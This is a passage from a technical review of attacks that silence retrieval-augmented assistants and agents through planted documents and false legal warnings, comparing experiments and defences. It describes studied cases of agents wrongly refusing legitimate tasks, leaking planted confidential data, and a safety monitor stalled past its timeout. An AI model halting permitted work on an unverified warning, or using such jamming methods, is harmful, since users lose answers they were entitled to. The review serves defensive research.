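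The result for gpt-5.4 is less clear. Its success on clean tasks fell from 88% to 71% under the cautious prompt, so some of the failures counted as induced over-abstention may have happened even without the warning. Xiao also ran most tasks only once per condition, and a second run could have gone differently. The exception was a set of 15 document-analysis tasks that gpt-5.4 attempted three times each. With the warning present, it completed 64% of these attempts under the normal prompt and 31% under the cautious one, which suggests the effect is real.

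In one transcript, deepseek-v4-pro was reviewing a file of software metrics and noticed that the visible banner contradicted the file's own record, which was marked "approved" and listed no restrictions. It relied on the banner anyway, and stopped to ask the user for confirmation before doing anything.

### Does the wording of a warning matter?

Xiao also tested whether agents react to the risk itself or to alarming language. The risk in this experiment was real because a document was under a litigation hold, a restriction connected with a lawsuit, and the correct response was to stop. One version announced the hold in capitals and prohibited any use of the document. The other gave only the facts, such as the case number and the date of a subpoena.

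The loud version stopped deepseek-v4-pro every time, and the factual version never did. The rates were 95% and 48% for gpt-5.4, and 43% and 14% for gemini-3-flash. But there were only seven tasks, so the differences for those two models could easily be chance. If wording made no difference, a split as extreme as deepseek-v4-pro's would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 1.6%.

The pattern also did not repeat consistently in a second set of seven tasks, about publishing documents, where the difference was zero for deepseek-v4-pro and slightly reversed for gemini-3-flash. The two versions differed in more than tone, since only the loud one told the agent what not to do. The experiment justifies further study of wording, but it can't show that agents respond to alarming words instead of risk.

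### Are safer models easier to silence?

Shafran and colleagues argue that safety training increases exposure to jamming, because a model that has learned to avoid harmful answers will refuse more readily. They compared their results with the models' scores on DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and was the easiest to jam.

This comparison covered only three models, all with 7 billion parameters, so the apparent pattern could easily be due to chance. The benchmark also tested a different version of Mistral from the one Shafran and colleagues attacked. Two other benchmarks, SALAD-Bench and ALERT, likewise rank Llama-2-7B as safest, but some SafetyBench evaluations place it below Llama-2-13B and both Vicuna models. Shafran and colleagues conclude that safety scores on these other benchmarks do not correlate with resistance to jamming.

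The system's prompt gives another reason to doubt that safety training was responsible. It told models to reply "I don't know" when they could not answer, and the optimisation stopped as soon as those words appeared, so many of the jammed replies may have had little to do with avoiding harm.

TabooRAG gives the argument more support because its documents work by making an answer seem dangerous or unlawful. Li and colleagues also found that, in five open models, these documents shifted internal activity towards the pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. But they did not compare the same model before and after safety training, which would be the most direct test.

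Xiao's experiment compares each model with itself, so differences between models can't explain the result. But the caution-first prompt told agents to stop at any sign of risk, so an agent that obeyed a false warning was doing what its developer had asked. The experiment shows that a badly written safety instruction can make an agent much easier to silence. Because it changes the prompt rather than the training, it doesn't show that better safety training would have the same effect.

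Some models barely respond to discouraging text from a tool. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant articles from a search index and had the search tool return an accurate notice that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models then declined to answer 97% of questions, up from 23%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 57%, up from 28%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they answered from memory instead. These were general-knowledge questions and the notice mentioned no danger, so the two larger Claude models might react differently to a false legal warning. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more advanced models are easier to silence.

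A model can't solve this by ignoring every warning, because some warnings are true. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave wrong or hedged answers to 35% to 47% of the questions after the search tool correctly reported that it had found nothing. In Xiao's factual version of the litigation hold, deepseek-v4-pro went ahead with all seven tasks when it should have stopped. Xiao also planted fake medical details and identity numbers as confidential data in the publishing tasks, and the three agents disclosed this data in two to four of seven cases with their normal prompts. A false compliance hold can look identical to a real one, so an agent has to check the claim against a record that the attacker can't edit.

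## Which defences keep an application answering, and what do they cost?

Most defences against prompt injection are meant to prevent a model from doing something harmful, such as forwarding private emails. For that purpose, the safest response to suspicious text is often to halt. But a muting attacker wants the application to stop answering, so a defence that halts whenever it suspects an injection causes the outage itself. The attacker then only needs text that triggers the detector, even if that text wouldn't silence the model.

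Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how long customers have to return a damaged item. The assistant retrieves five documents, one of which an attacker planted. The planted document falsely says a court has barred the company from discussing returns, and a detector correctly flags it.

If the application halts, the employee gets an error message even though the other four documents are fine. If it removes the planted document and continues, the employee gets an answer, as long as another document gives the return period. An attacker who can edit the only document containing the return period could add the false notice there, and removing that document would also remove the answer, so it is safer to cut only the suspect passage.

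The application can also fall back on another way of answering, such as a keyword search, a saved answer or a member of staff. This can work even if the detector misses the planted text, because the application only has to detect that the reply failed. But the fallback takes a second attempt, and a saved answer may be out of date.

False alarms also do more harm when the application halts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean documents and each question uses five documents, an application that halts at any flag would fail on about 4.9% of questions (1 − 0.99⁵) without any attack. An application that removes only the flagged documents would lose 1% of clean documents and could usually still answer. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* recommends testing safeguards for false positives for this reason.

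### When a safety check runs out of time

*From Shield to Target* tested a web agent that needed a safety model's approval for every action. Hidden text on a shopping site kept the safety model reasoning for so long that the researchers added a 30-second limit. They then compared blocking the action when time ran out with allowing it.

The agent completed five of ten tasks on the clean site and four under attack with no time limit. It completed three when the system blocked unchecked actions and six when the system allowed them. Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences, but the individual actions show a clear drawback to each rule. The blocking rule stopped 34 of 55 actions. Under the allowing rule, the agent entered payment details and placed an order even though 10 safety checks had timed out.

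Developers could use different rules for different actions. For example, they could let the agent keep searching when a check times out, but have it ask the user to confirm any payment. The experiment didn't test this compromise.

A better detector may not help much. A standard injection classifier gave the planted text less than a 0.1% probability of being an attack, and more capable safety models reasoned for longer than weaker ones because they followed the text's structure more closely. When several agents shared one safety model, a single poisoned document made the other agents wait about two minutes.

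### Filtering, rewording and retrieving more

Shafran and colleagues tested several defences against jamming, starting with a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely tokens.

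The optimised blocker documents, which are mostly gibberish, had an average perplexity of 290.64, compared with 15.93 for clean documents. Shafran and colleagues call the perplexity filter effective but report a ROC AUC of 0.05. ROC AUC is normally the probability that a randomly chosen blocker scores higher than a randomly chosen clean document, so 0.5 means the score is useless and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. Since blockers had much higher perplexity, the 0.05 must come from reading the score in the wrong direction. Reversing it gives 0.95, which is strong separation.

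The perplexity filter detects strange text, so it can miss an instruction written in plain English. Suo and colleagues found that perplexity also exposed their MutedRAG documents, but they blamed the clumsy way they had joined the parts and suggested having a model write a smoother version.

Another defence is to reword the user's question, since each blocker begins with a copy of the wording the attacker expects. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five paraphrases of each question. The system still retrieved the blocker for most of them, but the blocker jammed only 2% to 16% of them.

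Rewording also affects ordinary questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 14% of paraphrases lost an answer that the original wording would have produced, while 6% to 10% produced an answer that the original would not have. One question asked why people celebrate the Holi festival "in hindi". GPT-4 Turbo translated the question into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B then explained Passover instead. Each paraphrase also requires another model call, which can take several seconds.

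Rewording the user's question seems to work mainly against text tuned to one exact question. When Suo and colleagues tried it against MutedRAG, the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 rose slightly, from 94.7% to 97.1%. Shafran and colleagues paraphrased the stored documents instead, which brought jamming below 10%, but the system would have to rewrite its whole database, and its answers would probably get worse.

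Retrieving more documents gave mixed results. Retrieving ten documents instead of three reduced jamming from 72% to 26% on Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B. The MutedRAG attack became more successful as the number of documents grew. More documents make the prompt longer, and even seven were sometimes too many for the small models in Shafran and colleagues' test.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in documents

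The defences StruQ and SecAlign mark instructions and data as separate parts of the prompt, then fine-tune the model to follow only the instructions. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains an injection. SecAlign also trains it to be less likely to give the response the attacker wants.

Shafran and colleagues tested both on 20 questions. The table gives the share of questions jammed when the blocker was designed to produce a refusal citing missing information.

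| Model and type of blocker | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, plain instruction | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| Llama-7B, optimised text | 60% | 80% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, plain instruction | 55% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised text | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, plain instruction | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, optimised text | 35% | 50% | 5% |

StruQ did not stop instruction injection on Llama-7B, where jamming rose from 45% to 60%, although Shafran and colleagues write that it "defeats instruction injection". The rise is only three questions out of 20, too few to show that StruQ made things worse, but the result does show that it failed to help. On the other two models, StruQ greatly reduced jamming by plain instructions but not by optimised text.

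SecAlign did much better, and attacks jammed no more than 20% of questions in any test. It may also make the model ignore legitimate instructions, but Shafran and colleagues did not measure this. They also didn't test SecAlign on fluent false warnings like TabooRAG's, which contain no instructions that the model could ignore.

### Which defences restore correct answers?

A system that no longer refuses may still give a wrong answer, so Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted correct answers as well as successful attacks in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran the three 2024 jamming methods on 100 questions from Natural Questions, using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

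| Defence | Plain instruction | Passage written by a model | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Perplexity filter | 15% | 12% | 26% |
| Query paraphrasing | 11% | 2% | 37% |
| RobustRAG | 42% | 78% | 76% |
| TrustRAG | 75% | 74% | 76% |
| AstuteRAG | 78% | 73% | 82% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 78% | 81% |

InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support an answer. AstuteRAG compares the documents with what the model already knows, and TrustRAG does the same after filtering out suspicious documents. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each document and combines them. The last three defences work well against muting attacks.

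Falling back on the model's own knowledge suits this test because the questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which the model has probably learned. It would help much less with a company's private records. Some of the restored answers were also wrong. Under TrustRAG, plain instructions caused a refusal for only 1% of questions, but 75% were answered correctly, so the other 24% got neither a refusal nor a correct answer.

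The perplexity filter had no effect on optimised text, although Shafran and colleagues had found such text easy to separate from clean documents. One possible reason is that an AUC covers every possible cut-off, whereas a working filter uses only one, and a cautious cut-off may let blockers through. The benchmark also allowed several planted texts per question. Its retrieval scores on HotpotQA imply that these sometimes filled all five places, so there may have been no clean document left to use.

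Adding more correct texts to the database helped a great deal. In a moderately expanded version of Natural Questions, the three attacks succeeded on 1% to 5% of questions, and at least 94% of answers were correct, partly because the correct texts pushed most of the planted ones out of the top five retrieved texts. Adding texts is a good defence for well-documented subjects, but it can't protect a fact that only one document records.

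### Tests that count completed tasks

Researchers testing defences for agents usually report how many attacks succeed, but an agent that does nothing would score perfectly on that measure. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also measures the share of user tasks completed with and without an attack. It divides the attack success rate by the share of tasks completed under attack to show the risk relative to useful work.

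Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, report all three measurements for seven defences, averaged over five models. Their attacks are designed to change the result of a task, for example by inflating a refund, not to silence the agent. The results therefore show how much each defence reduces useful work but do not directly measure protection against muting.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
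|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 83.7% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting (marks tool results as outside text) | 98.7% | 85.8% | 15.6% |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after each tool result) | 98.5% | 89.4% | 10.4% |
| DRIFT, removal only | 98.0% | 93.3% | 6.6% |
| DRIFT, removal and plan checks | 88.9% | 83.4% | 7.0% |
| ARGUS (checks the evidence for each action) | 78.9% | 69.8% | 9.8% |
| Progent (limits tool calls with a policy) | 74.9% | 65.0% | 15.4% |
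| CaMeL (tracks where each value came from) | 13.3% | 13.9% | 1.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent also completed almost none of its tasks. This is partly because the benchmark's tasks often need values from retrieved content, and CaMeL accepts important values only from trusted fields. DRIFT's removal step finds suspect text in a tool result, deletes it and lets the agent continue. Its ratio of successful attacks to completed tasks is 0.07 (6.6 ÷ 93.3), slightly lower than CaMeL's 0.09 and far lower than the 0.20 with no defence. Adding plan checks only reduced the number of completed tasks.

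This is good evidence for removing text and continuing, although the removal step needs extra model calls. In a closer look at two models, the filter deleted legitimate content in fewer than 5% of runs. It removed 78% to 85% of attacks that gave the agent instructions, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or its meaning. An unobtrusive false statement that a document is under a legal hold is closer to the second kind, so the filter would probably miss many such statements.

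### Checking a warning against the records

Xiao tested provenance-aware verification, a defence designed for false warnings. Each record has a label showing how trustworthy its source is. If a warning comes only from an untrusted source, the agent checks it against official records or the content itself. If the check confirms the risk, the agent stops. Otherwise, it does the task and may mention the warning.

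The table shows how often agents completed legitimate tasks despite a false warning.

| Tasks and model | Normal prompt | Caution-first prompt | Provenance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 document tasks, deepseek-v4-pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| 15 document tasks, gpt-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| 15 document tasks, gemini-3-flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| 16 publishing tasks, deepseek-v4-pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
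| 16 publishing tasks, gpt-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 16 publishing tasks, gemini-3-flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The gains on document tasks are large compared with the caution-first prompt, but much of the improvement comes from undoing that prompt's harm. The normal prompt did nearly as well for two of the models and just as well for gemini-3-flash. For gpt-5.4 on publishing tasks, the rise from 31% to 38% represents a single task and is still below the normal prompt's 50%. This defence makes most sense for an application that needs a cautious agent and can't use the normal prompt.

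It also depends on trustworthy labels, which Xiao supplied. A real application would have to create them, perhaps by marking everything from the web as external and everything from its own records system as official. This is harder when many people upload files to a shared database. A real attacker would also leave out the false warning's admission that nobody had validated it.

The agents relied on more than the labels. When Xiao forged the label on the document tasks to make the warning seem official, the agents still completed most of the tasks, apparently because they checked the approval records. When Xiao changed those records too, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, as they should have. So the official records need the strongest protection.

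The defence did not reliably protect confidential information. In seven publishing tasks containing fake personal data, leaks fell from three to two for deepseek-v4-pro and from four to one for gemini-3-flash, but rose from two to three for gpt-5.4. These numbers are too small to show whether the defence helps or harms confidentiality.

### What can developers do around the model?

NIST (2025) concludes that current mitigations "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques" and suggests designing applications on the assumption that injections may succeed. For muting attacks, this means making sure that one bad document can't leave the user without a response. Frichette recommends several such measures against Claude's refusal trigger string, some of which also work against other attacks.

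| Measure | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting refusal codes | Replies stopped by a safety classifier | Refusals in ordinary words and empty replies that end normally |
| Pruning poisoned history | Refusals that return with every new question | A document that the application will fetch again |
| Filtering known strings | Published triggers and printed token names | New wording and disguised tokens |
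| Separating fetching from reasoning | Instructions and stop tokens that affect the model reading a page | False facts passed on as ordinary data |
| Time and cost limits | Decoy problems, loops and endless pages | Quick refusals and blank replies |
| Alerts on silent failures | Unusual numbers of refusals, empty replies or skipped steps | An attack on one rarely asked question |

A refusal code is useful only if the application acts on it. Before retrying, the application should remove the content it fetched most recently. If it can't tell which text caused the refusal, it can restart with just the user's question, but it will lose the earlier conversation. Frichette also suggests quarantining sessions that keep producing refusals until someone has cleaned them. This contains the problem, but the user needs a fresh session to avoid waiting for the cleanup.

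A developer can separate fetching from reasoning by having one model read each page and pass a few fixed fields, such as a date and a price, to a second model that answers the user. If a page silences the first model, the second can still use the other pages and tell the user that one was unreadable. NIST similarly suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting models reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces. One such interface in Xiao's experiments, a retail ordering system, discarded any text outside its expected fields, so the false warnings never reached the agent. But fixed fields don't suit a request to summarise a long article, because they leave out most of what the user wants.

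Operating systems routinely limit time and resource use, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats attacks that drain an agent's tokens as ordinary denial of service on a system that lacks such limits. One planted puzzle can use up a limit set for the whole task, so it is better to give each document its own limit and reserve some tokens for the reply. The agent can then skip a slow document and still answer. The limits can't be too tight, because some legitimate documents take a long time to analyse.

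Alerts need to cover replies that the software counts as successful even though they are empty, contain a refusal or skip an expected step. A developer can record how often these replies occur and investigate when the numbers rise. Regularly asking the live system questions with known answers would also reveal a general failure, but it would probably miss jamming, which affects only particular questions. Users therefore also need an easy way to report missing answers.
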